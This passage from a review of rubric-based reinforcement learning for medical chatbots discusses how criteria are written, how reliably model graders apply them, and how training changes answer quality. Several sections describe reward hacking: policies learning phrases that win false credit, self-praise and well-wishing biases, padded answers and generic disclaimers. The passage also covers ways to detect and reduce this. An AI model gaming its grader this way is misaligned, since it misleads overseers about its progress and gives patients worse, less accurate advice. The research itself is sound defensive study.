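The bottom row of the table comes from an attempt to reuse the physicians' work. Lyu and colleagues noticed that the same concerns recurred across the edits, so they grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles. Each principle applies to a type of situation, defined by the case's urgency or uncertainty, whether the user is a professional, or which of 21 tasks the user wants done. Under one principle for possibly urgent cases, a response should use calm language, give next steps in order, and state clearly when and where to seek care.

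For each new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the situation, retrieves an average of about 23 matching principles and turns them into criteria. On the original 7,034 questions, a policy trained with these criteria did about as well as one trained with the rubrics that physicians had revised one by one. Generating the criteria takes no further physician time, so the researchers could also add 16,872 questions, which raised the score on HealthBench Hard from 0.244 to 0.272 and the safety score from 0.807 to 0.872.

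Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, went further and used the general criteria directly, without rewriting them for each question. They started with criteria physicians had written for HealthBench's health data tasks, such as summarising notes and interpreting lab results. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, and experts then corrected the groups, removed outliers and settled the final wording. For example, criteria such as preserving a patient's details accurately and not inventing laboratory results were combined into one rule against making unsupported claims. This produced 29 criteria. Two domain experts checked 500 of the groupings, a tenth of the total, with 95% agreement.

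Many criteria on a general list are irrelevant to any one question, so a language model first rates the relevance of all 29 and keeps only those that fit. When Yang and colleagues applied all 29 to every question, Qwen3-8B scored 0.051 on held-out health data tasks, compared with 0.345 with selection. Qwen3-32B scored 0.279 without selection and 0.416 with it.

Policies trained on the selected criteria did better than those trained on rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written for each prompt, and nearly as well as those trained on the physicians' original rubrics. They also did well on CSEDB, a Chinese medical test with its own criteria for safety and effectiveness. One drawback of the simplification is that all the selected criteria count equally in training, so meeting a formatting requirement can add as much to the reward as warning about a dangerous drug. Yang and colleagues also warn against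 applying general criteria where a case needs its own expert judgement.

### Agreement among models

Some developers use other models to check a model's criteria. A job title in a prompt can make this process look more clinical than it is. The "senior clinical rubric writer" in *MedSonor* (2026), a paper on teaching medical models to use audio, is a language model that reads the conversation and a reference answer. Another prompt then has a model remove criteria that are redundant or logically reversed.

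*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) relies on agreement between models from different companies. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write 20 to 30 criteria for a question without seeing one another's lists. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes errors and groups criteria that make the same point. A criterion is kept only if all three of the first models proposed some version of it. Each rubric has at most ten of these criteria, plus two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness. The dataset covers 5,166 prompts, and clinicians wrote none of the 49,046 question-specific criteria.

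Two medical experts judged samples of the criteria for 17 questions, 136 from the full process and 136 from a single model, without knowing which method had produced each one. Each rated 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86.8% and 86.0% of the single model's. They rated nearly all the criteria in both sets medically valid, so the agreement step mainly removed criteria that were valid but not clinically relevant.

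The agreed rubrics had a similar benefit in training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 0.327 on HealthBench Hard when trained with them, compared with 0.236 to 0.260 when trained with rubrics from a single model, depending on which model wrote them.

Zhu and colleagues then changed the scoring. With yes-or-no verdicts, an answer that leaves something out gets the same 0 as an answer that gets it wrong. Their grader has three verdicts: correct (+1), missing (0) and wrong (−1). If a criterion asks for an explanation of how to take a baby's temperature, a correct method earns a point, leaving it out earns nothing, and a false instruction loses a point. The rubric writer no longer has to predict each possible mistake and write a negative criterion for it. This raised the score to 0.364.

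A final step deals with groups in which all eight answers receive the same reward. The researchers split the answers into four pairs and ask a model which answer in each pair is better. They ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and ignore the preference if it changes. A consistent winner receives an advantage of +1 and the loser −1. With this step, the score reached 0.390, the highest of any of these methods with a model of this size.

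The version trained with the tie-breaking step scored 75% on a test of following instructions, compared with 44% for the version without it. The step can hardly explain the whole difference. Over three passes through 5,166 prompts, the algorithm compared about 15,500 groups of answers, and only 90 of them gained a usable preference from the pairwise comparison. Zhu and colleagues trained each version once, so much of the difference may be due to chance.

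The same test suggests a possible drawback of requiring agreement. The starting model scored 87%, and the policies trained on one model's rubrics scored between 81% and 83%. The policy trained on the agreed rubrics, with the same yes-or-no scoring, scored 45%. This was again a single run, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can discard useful criteria that only one or two models wrote. The three models may also make the same mistake, which the rule would then keep.

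Starting from nearly the same 4-billion-parameter model, ConRub-Med scored 0.390 on HealthBench Hard with no clinician-written criteria, ORBIT 0.373 with borrowed ones, and *ClinAlign* 0.229 with rubrics that physicians had revised. These scores don't show that physicians' involvement makes results worse, because the prompts, graders and length of training also differed. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped within 20 training steps, when the score levelled off, while ORBIT's basic run on 2,082 dialogues lasted 320. Only the comparisons within each paper give much evidence about who should write the criteria.

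### How much of the physicians' intent gets through

Experts who review generated criteria usually approve of them. In ORBIT, a physician reviewed 686 criteria from 60 cases and rated 90.7% clinically meaningful. Reviewers in these checks judge whether the listed criteria are sensible, so the checks can't identify missing ones.

In *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) took 254 HealthBench conversations, with about 2,500 physician-written criteria, and measured how many of those criteria an automatic system would also produce.

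Their system starts from medical sources, while ORBIT starts from physicians' rubrics. It searches a list of authoritative websites, combines the most relevant passages and breaks them into single facts. It separately identifies what the user wants and which important details are missing from the question. It drafts a rubric from the facts and this analysis, then checks the draft against the facts and fills any gaps. The process takes about 43 seconds per question.

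In the first version of the paper, the rubrics covered 60% of the physicians' criteria. In the August 2026 revision, they covered 50%. The score for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote directly from the question fell from 55% to 41%, and the score for a fixed, general-purpose rubric fell from 20% to 4%. Since every score fell, the researchers probably became stricter about what counts as a match. On LLMEval-Med, their system covered 32% of the experts' points.

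By the revised count, a system with access to good medical sources missed half of the physicians' criteria, and only 29% of its own criteria matched any of theirs. Many of the extra criteria may be sound, as the favourable reviews of other generated rubrics suggest, but using them as rewards would still direct training towards things the physicians had not thought worth including.

The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. On a subset of the HealthBench conversations, coverage fell by 14.6 percentage points without the step that works out the user's needs, but by only 0.4 without the step that breaks the medical evidence into facts. Models seem to find the textbook content of a rubric fairly easily. They are more likely to miss the physician's view of the person asking, such as what that person already knows, and what the doctor would need to find out first.

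A harder test used pairs of answers that were identical except that one got a critical clinical fact wrong. With the system's rubrics, a grader preferred the correct answer in 38% of pairs and declared a tie in the other 62%. It preferred the correct answer in 30% of pairs with GPT-4o's rubrics and in 19% with no rubrics.

Chen and colleagues used their rubrics to correct answers rather than to train a policy. One model compared each answer with a rubric and listed edits, and a smaller model made them. Editing from the physicians' rubrics raised the average score by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the system's rubrics, 6.7 for GPT-4o's and 5.5 for the model's own criticism. The physicians' rubrics had an advantage because the researchers also used them to score the edited answers.

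Complete coverage would be an unreasonable target. The physicians in Lyu and colleagues' study were unanimous on only 55.2% of the answer pairs they compared. Two physicians writing rubrics for the same question would surely differ too, so some of the missing half must reflect one doctor's preferences.

Generated rubrics miss many of the physicians' criteria, yet policies trained on them can do as well as policies trained on physicians' rubrics. Reference answers explain part of this. Chen and colleagues' system had none, whereas the model in Gunjal and colleagues' best run could read an approved answer to each question. Another likely reason is that training teaches habits. A policy that earns points for asking about missing details in thousands of conversations will start to ask about them in others, even if many of the rubrics are incomplete. The success of 29 general criteria in *Health-SCORE*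 supports this explanation.

### What the saving costs

Even the quickest *ClinConsensus* case took 8 hours of writing, including the scenario and reference answer. At the $24 an hour that Lyu and colleagues paid, that would cost $192, about 90 times the cost of having physicians correct a model's draft. At $192 each, 7,034 cases would cost about $1.35 million.

Lyu and colleagues varied the number of training questions from 1,000 to 20,000 while holding total computation fixed, so the model trained on the smaller sets more times. Scores on HealthBench Hard rose with each increase, most steeply up to 5,000 questions. A developer with a fixed budget who wants a better average score should therefore probably buy many lightly edited rubrics instead of fewer, more careful ones.

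Methods for extending expert work tend to filter out criteria that apply to one case and hardly any other. *Health-SCORE* removes case-specific items as outliers when it forms its groups, and ConRub-Med drops any criterion that only one model produced. When a physician writes a rubric from scratch, such a criterion can be the reason for including the case.

In the invented example of the six-week-old with a fever, the most important criterion is that the answer tells the parent the baby needs emergency assessment today. An answer could meet a more general criterion, such as "explains when to seek urgent care", by telling the parent to watch the baby overnight and go to hospital if warning signs appear. That advice would be reasonable for most children with a fever, but it could cause a dangerous delay for a baby this young.

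The mistake would barely change an average score. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 conversations in a test depend on a criterion of this kind, worth half the available points in each. A policy that failed the criterion in all ten would lose 0.005 from its overall score, less than half the gap between the physicians' rubrics and the model's in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison.

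## How reliably a model applies the criteria

Even a well-written criterion helps only if the grader applies it correctly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the grader receives the conversation, the policy's answer and the full list of criteria. For each criterion, it returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. It has no reference answer, so it relies on the wording of the criterion and its own medical knowledge.

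A grader can wrongly mark a criterion as met or unmet. In the earlier fever example, answers 1 and 2 both earned 0.50, the group's mean, although answer 1 gave the emergency advice and answer 2 didn't. If the grader wrongly credits answer 2 with that advice, its reward rises to 1.00 and the group's mean to 0.625. Answer 2 then has an advantage of +0.375 and answer 1 has −0.125, so training discourages answer 1, which would have sent the baby to hospital.

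Wrongly rejecting the advice in answer 1 would do more damage in that group, lowering that answer's advantage to −0.375. Over a long training run, though, false credit is usually more serious because the policy can learn what triggers it.

Suppose a grader wrongly credits a share $a$ of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share $b$ of met ones, purely at random. An unmet criterion then earns $a$ on average and a met one earns $1-b$, so the difference between them is:

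$$J = 1 - a - b$$

With $a = 0.15$ and $b = 0.10$, $J$ is 0.75, so the policy's reward signal is weaker but still favors answers that meet the criterion. If certain phrases trigger the false credit, the policy can learn to use them. For answers containing those phrases, $a$ may be close to 1, and meeting the criterion then adds almost nothing to the reward.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors, most of them in mathematics. In one study, a model trained with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after training without errors. In another, a checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They also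 found that rubric graders err mostly by accepting too much.

*Baichuan-M2* reports a different mistake with negative criteria, in which the grader judges whether the answer is good rather than whether it meets the criterion, and so returns the opposite of the correct verdict. If a grader did this with the aspirin criterion, the three safe fever answers would each lose 8 points and the answer recommending aspirin would lose none. With positive weights and clipping, the four rewards would be 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.35, with a mean of about 0.29. Training would make the aspirin answer slightly more likely and answer 1 less likely.

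The Baichuan team works around this problem with a separate prompt for negative criteria, which asks for the judgment of quality that graders tend to make anyway. Mahmoud and colleagues use one prompt for both positive and negative criteria and explain the difference with examples, such as returning "false" when a concise answer is checked against "Is overly verbose". Their medical criteria all have positive weights, so their error rates don't show whether the examples work.

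### Agreement with clinicians

OpenAI's check of its HealthBench grader against physicians was reassuring, but Williams, Rutunda and colleagues got a much less favourable result in Rwanda (*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). They collected about 3,000 answers to community health workers' questions, some written by language models and some by clinicians. Six other clinicians and five models then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 general criteria. A model counted as matching the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

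| Grader | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Where it differed from clinicians | Odds of a higher rating for a longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Mixed | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | Mixed | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Harsher on 8 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | More lenient on 8 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | Mixed | 1.98 |

The last column gives the factor by which the odds of a higher rating change when an answer is one standard deviation longer. This factor was 1.20 for the clinicians, and three of the five models favoured length far more than they did. Every model except GPT-5 was also too lenient about irrelevant content. In an evaluation, these biases make long answers look somewhat better than they are, but in training they would teach a policy to pad its answers.

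None of the models matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The models gave almost every answer a perfect score, including answers in which local clinicians saw a problem. The best single model matched the clinicians on four criteria, and combining models into a weighted jury raised that only to five.

The models may have done badly partly because the criteria were general. A HealthBench criterion might be whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance, whereas the models in the Rwandan study had to rate qualities such as understanding of the local context, with no Rwandan guidelines in the prompt. The clinicians also disagreed among themselves about what good care is, which limits how closely any grader could agree with them. Pairs of clinicians had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.32, and pairs of one model and one clinician averaged 0.22, where 0 means no more agreement than chance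 and 1 means complete agreement.

Graders do better when the categories are clear. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories that physicians used. It agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Specific criteria can also help small graders. Gunjal and colleagues found that using a rubric instead of rating answers directly brought small graders closer to human preferences and narrowed the gap between them and larger models.

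All these studies measured agreement on a fixed set of answers. During training, the answers shift toward whatever the grader rewards.

### What happens to the errors during training

Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, three models from different companies. They first compared the panel's majority vote with verdicts from several cheaper graders, using model-written criteria to check an untrained policy's answers to 1,000 medical prompts. The last two columns are shares of all verdicts.

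| Grader | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

The researchers also compared the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, since a grader could agree with the panel but not with doctors. They used macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on met and unmet criteria so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, while the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. GPT-OSS-120B therefore matched the experts about as closely as the panel's members did. The panel is useful as a second opinion, but its verdicts can't be assumed to be correct.

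The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o mini as the grader and once with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. They call this the exploitation rate:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, n_j\, u_j}{\sum_j w_j\, n_j}$$

The sums cover every criterion for 300 test prompts. $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, $n_j$ is 1 if the grader credits it now but didn't at the previous check, and $u_j$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. Suppose the grader newly credits an answer about fever for its emergency advice, worth 10 points, and its feeding advice, worth 3. If the panel unanimously rejects only the credit for emergency advice, the rate is 10/13, or 77%. The rate leaves out any credit that even one panel member accepts,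 so it probably understates the problem.

With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end the panel judged about two thirds of the policy's apparent gains not to be real. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. For larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, also trained with GPT-4o mini, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

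The grader's ordinary mistakes may explain part of the rise. As a policy runs out of things to learn, fewer of its new credits reflect real progress, so mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits. But with GPT-OSS-120B the rate showed no upward trend, even after the policy's progress had levelled off, so this can't be the whole explanation.

As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using physician-written criteria and a different grader. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. They write that the first policy lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but their scores give about 19%. Even with the weak grader, the policy ended well above its starting point, so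 the main loss was the improvement it missed. Each version was trained only once.

### A stopping signal without a grader

The training reward did not show this decline. With GPT-4o mini, it was still at or near its peak when training ended. Running the three-model panel throughout training would reveal the problem, but it is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal in the policy's probabilities.

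At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in view and without it. The difference is the self-internalization gap:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because an answer written to satisfy a rubric is less likely when the rubric is left out of the prompt. As the gap approaches zero, the policy increasingly writes without the rubric what it would have written with it.

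This works because the untrained model is already good at following a rubric it can see. It scored 0.25 on the panel's verdicts when it couldn't see the rubric and 0.75 when it could. Training is meant to make its answers without the rubric more like its answers with it, and tricks that only fool the grader don't help with that.

In all four main runs, two medical and two scientific, the gap tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training, and its best point was always within 100 steps of the panel score's best point. The researchers also compared stopping rules for three sizes of policy trained on medical prompts with GPT-4o mini. Stopping by the gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score, while stopping at the highest training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. A developer can use the gap to decide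 when to stop training, but this doesn't recover what the policy would have learned from a better grader.

### How answers earn credit they don't deserve

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion but the whole panel rejected it. One language model described the fault in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three groups. The researchers removed the subject matter from these descriptions, so the examples here are invented and continue the fever case.

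- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion is "asks about feeding and the number of wet nappies". The answer asks only about feeding, and the grader credits it.
- **Content inferred but not stated (34.6%).** The criterion is "says the baby needs emergency assessment today". The answer says that fever in young babies can be serious, and the grader assumes that the parent will understand the rest.
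- **A match on topic alone (29.4%).** The criterion is "gives 38°C as the threshold for fever". The answer explains how to use a thermometer but gives no threshold.

GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and changed little during training or between medicine and science. Physicians could prevent some errors of the first kind by splitting compound criteria. The second kind is harder to prevent because people often do leave the obvious unsaid, and it is usually sensible to fill in the gap. But when the response is for a worried parent, the unstated part may be the instruction the parent needs.

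In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with the physicians' own criteria and weights. They used GPT-4o mini as the grader in one run and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in another. In both runs, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell, so clinician-written criteria don't prevent this divergence.

They call one cause vacuous credit, meaning credit for information or an action that is completely absent from the answer. In their example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still marks the criterion as met.

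To test how much graders depend on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 removed everything needed to meet that criterion and left the general statements in place. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed general statements instead, as a control, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. GPT-4o mini's rate was therefore only 11 percentage points lower when the required content was removed than when general statements were.

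Most unmet criteria in an ordinary answer are easy to reject because the answer doesn't mention the subject, which is how GPT-4o mini can wrongly credit only about 10% of all criteria and still produce these figures. The edited answers are harder to judge because they have the right topic and tone but lack the required content. A policy under training is likely to produce more and more answers like these, since they are easier to write than correct answers and often earn the same points. The test depends on GPT-5.5 having deleted everything relevant, and some of the original credits may already have been wrong.

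### Planting a bias on purpose

Real graders have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known biases to a grader. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, rewarding it with the usual rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second grader detected a chosen feature. The rubric score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus equaled half that range.

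| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Blessings and good wishes | 68 | 43.2 |
| Praise for its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |

A policy that learned to praise itself scored lower than the untrained model, which scored 42.8. The policy never learned to exploit a fourth bias, towards a particular format.

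Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tends to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps, good wishes were about equally common in answers with high and low rubric scores, while self-praise was more common in low-scoring ones. This makes sense for health conversations, where a kind closing remark is normal and ordinary training may already encourage it. But the HealthBench evidence covers only three exploited biases, and because the bonus was large, the experiment shows how exploitation can develop but not how often real graders cause it.

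Because the researchers had planted the biases, they also knew when exploitation started and could test detection methods against that point. They built a language-model agent that compares answers from different stages of training without seeing the planted bonus. On the three HealthBench runs, it located the start of exploitation to within seven steps. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed all three. A single answer that wishes the patient well looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when nearly every answer does so.

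### Better graders and less dependence on them

A more accurate grader is the best-supported remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader raised the final HealthBench score from 0.277 to 0.316 and cut the final exploitation rate by more than two-thirds. A more accurate grader still makes errors, and it can't help with qualities that the rubric doesn't check.

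GPT-OSS-20B looks like a sensible compromise because its agreement with the panel was within two percentage points of the larger version's, though the researchers didn't train a policy with it. Grading each criterion in a separate call offers little benefit, since it changed agreement with experts on medical answers by less than 1.5 points. Adding graders helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes.

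Developers can also train the grader to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which researchers trained a grader on short strings that had fooled it. The average number of false credits during a run fell from 655 to 42, and the training prevented all eight collapses that false credit had caused. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained graders 9% to 31% of the time. Health answers would probably be harder to protect, because an answer that implies the right advice without giving it contains no distinctive string to train on.

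Fan and Yoon instead make the grader look for evidence. For each criterion, the grader gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer meets the criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. An answer that never asks where the stent patient lives should score near 0 for content, however highly the grader rates the rest.

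Their full method, MetaRubric, also rewrites unclear criteria during training, adjusts weights, and rewards answers from which a small model can recover the key facts. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 out of 100 with MetaRubric and 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points, while keeping the criteria and weights fixed lowered it by 3.2. An ordinary grader with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, scored 13.3. The evidence checks address a real fault, but these single runs don't show that they are worth the extra complexity.

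Rubric dropout makes the grader's mistakes harder to exploit without changing the grader. At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria before calculating the reward. The same reduced rubric applies to every answer in a group, so their scores remain comparable. A phrase that fools the grader on one criterion adds nothing to the reward when that criterion is removed, while an answer that is better in many respects still tends to score higher.

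An 8-billion-parameter policy was trained on model-written medical criteria with GPT-4o mini as the grader, and tested on HealthBench Hard with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger grader. Without dropout, the policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. The table gives Sonnet's average score over steps 400 to 600.

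| Policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |

Dropout slowed the decline but hardly changed the peak, which for the largest policy was 30.9% without dropout and 31.5% with it. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would have done about as well, so dropout mainly protects against training for too long. Removing 60% of the criteria made the result slightly worse than using no dropout. Dropout also raises a concern for health rubrics that Yang and colleagues didn't test. In the fever example, 50% dropout would remove the criterion for emergency advice from about half of the comparisons, and in those the policy would gain nothing by including the advice.

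Developers can also train without a grader. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), a frozen copy of the starting model acts as a teacher. The policy writes one answer from the prompt alone. The teacher, which also has the rubric, calculates its own probabilities for the next word at each point in that answer. Training then moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives feedback on every word instead of one score for the whole answer, and it avoided about a million grader calls in the medical experiment.

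Across four models and two medical tests, self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for GRPO with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Self-distillation gained more on the test with model-written rubrics (8.8 points, compared with 7.1 for GRPO), but GRPO gained more on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics (4.8 points, compared with 3.4 for self-distillation). So it isn't clear that a developer who cares about physicians' criteria should stop using a grader, even a weak one.

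The stronger argument for self-distillation is that it led to fewer false statements than GRPO did. Rezaei and colleagues had a language model check the medical claims in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 300 HealthBench prompts. Before training, the average answer made 15.8 claims, of which 30.5% were false. After GRPO, it made 38.4 claims, of which 45.1% were false. After self-distillation, it made 25.8 claims, of which 35.1% were false. The average answer therefore contained roughly 5 false claims before training, 17 after GRPO and 9 after self-distillation.

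With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as its grader, GRPO matched self-distillation on the medical rubrics (36.7 versus 36.8) and beat it in science (39.2 versus 35.9). Self-distillation is limited by its teacher, which is just the starting model given the rubric. If that model hasn't learned that a fever in a six-week-old baby is an emergency, it can copy the advice from a rubric that mentions it but can't supply it otherwise.

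## What happens to qualities the rubric does not check

Even a perfect grader would check only what the rubric lists. Suppose two answers about the six-week-old with a fever both meet all four useful criteria and avoid aspirin. One is short, and the other adds four paragraphs about childhood rashes, one of which is wrong. Both earn 20 points out of 20, so the training reward does not favor the short one.

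Leaving a quality out of the rubric wouldn't by itself make answers worse. But the policy has no access to the rubric, so it earns more points by saying more, and every extra statement may be false or irrelevant. The reward rises when an extra statement matches a criterion and usually doesn't fall when it is a mistake.

Developers could list faults too, but this is harder because a physician can write down what the parent needs to hear but not every way an answer could mislead or distract. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chemistry rubric on testing for carbon dioxide, which awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer earns the same 9 points if it adds an unnecessary remark about how the milky substance behaves in acid, which few rubric writers would think to forbid.

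They also derive a limit on how far missing criteria can mislead training. Assume that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of every criterion that matters, whether or not the rubric includes it. Let $g_{\text{full}}$ be the average change that training would make to the policy's parameters with the complete list, and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ the change it makes with the actual rubric. Then:

$$\lVert g_{\text{full}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \le S \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} |w_j|$$

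$S$ measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion to the rubric lowers the limit on the error, but the actual error may be far below that limit. For example, a missing criterion that every answer meets makes no difference to training.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy using model-written criteria and their stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Their panel of three leading models then compared the policy's answers to 500 prompts with the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

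For the comparison without a rubric, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. The last column gives the change when they repeated the test on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
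| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Grading errors explain part of the decline. Training with GPT-4o mini, a weaker grader, lowered overall quality by 2.26 points, more than twice the decline with the better grader. But the decline with the better grader was still substantial, and the trained policy also did better on the rubric when the panel applied it, so grading errors can't easily explain the rest.

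The judges without a rubric still had instructions that favoured short answers. Conciseness was one of the five qualities, and the judges also had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those are sensible standards for health advice, but a judge with different instructions might have given completeness more weight. No clinicians or patients took part in this comparison, so it doesn't show that they would prefer the original model.

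The effect was much smaller on HealthBench. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts when it used the physicians' criteria, and preferred the original on 57% when it used no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's better balance between things to include and things to avoid. That can't explain the smaller drop in the ratings, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges giving those ratings didn't see them. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers grew to 1.7 times their original length on these questions, compared with 2.8 times in the other test. Neither test shows the effect of training on criteria written by physicians.

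### Presence and absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the training rubrics by what the grader has to check. Presence criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something, carried 8.6%. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

The table shows how the trained policy changed on each kind of criterion in the training rubrics. The last two columns give the weighted share of criteria its answers met.

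| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several named items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

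Overall, the policy met 42.5% of presence criteria after training, up from 27.6%, but its score on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

Safety disclaimers increased the most. A typical criterion for them requires the answer to tell the user to consult a healthcare provider before doing anything. That advice fits almost any health question, so a policy can learn to add it to every answer. The parent of the six-week-old needs to hear that the baby needs emergency assessment today, and the generic advice would be a poor substitute. A parent who sees it in every reply may also stop noticing it.

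Excessive length can itself be a fault, and physicians can write a criterion against it if they think to. The 10,900-character reply to "My baby has a fever" failed two physician-written criteria. One requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The other requires the answer either to find out the missing details that decide whether the case is an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that a policy trained with the paper's method met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

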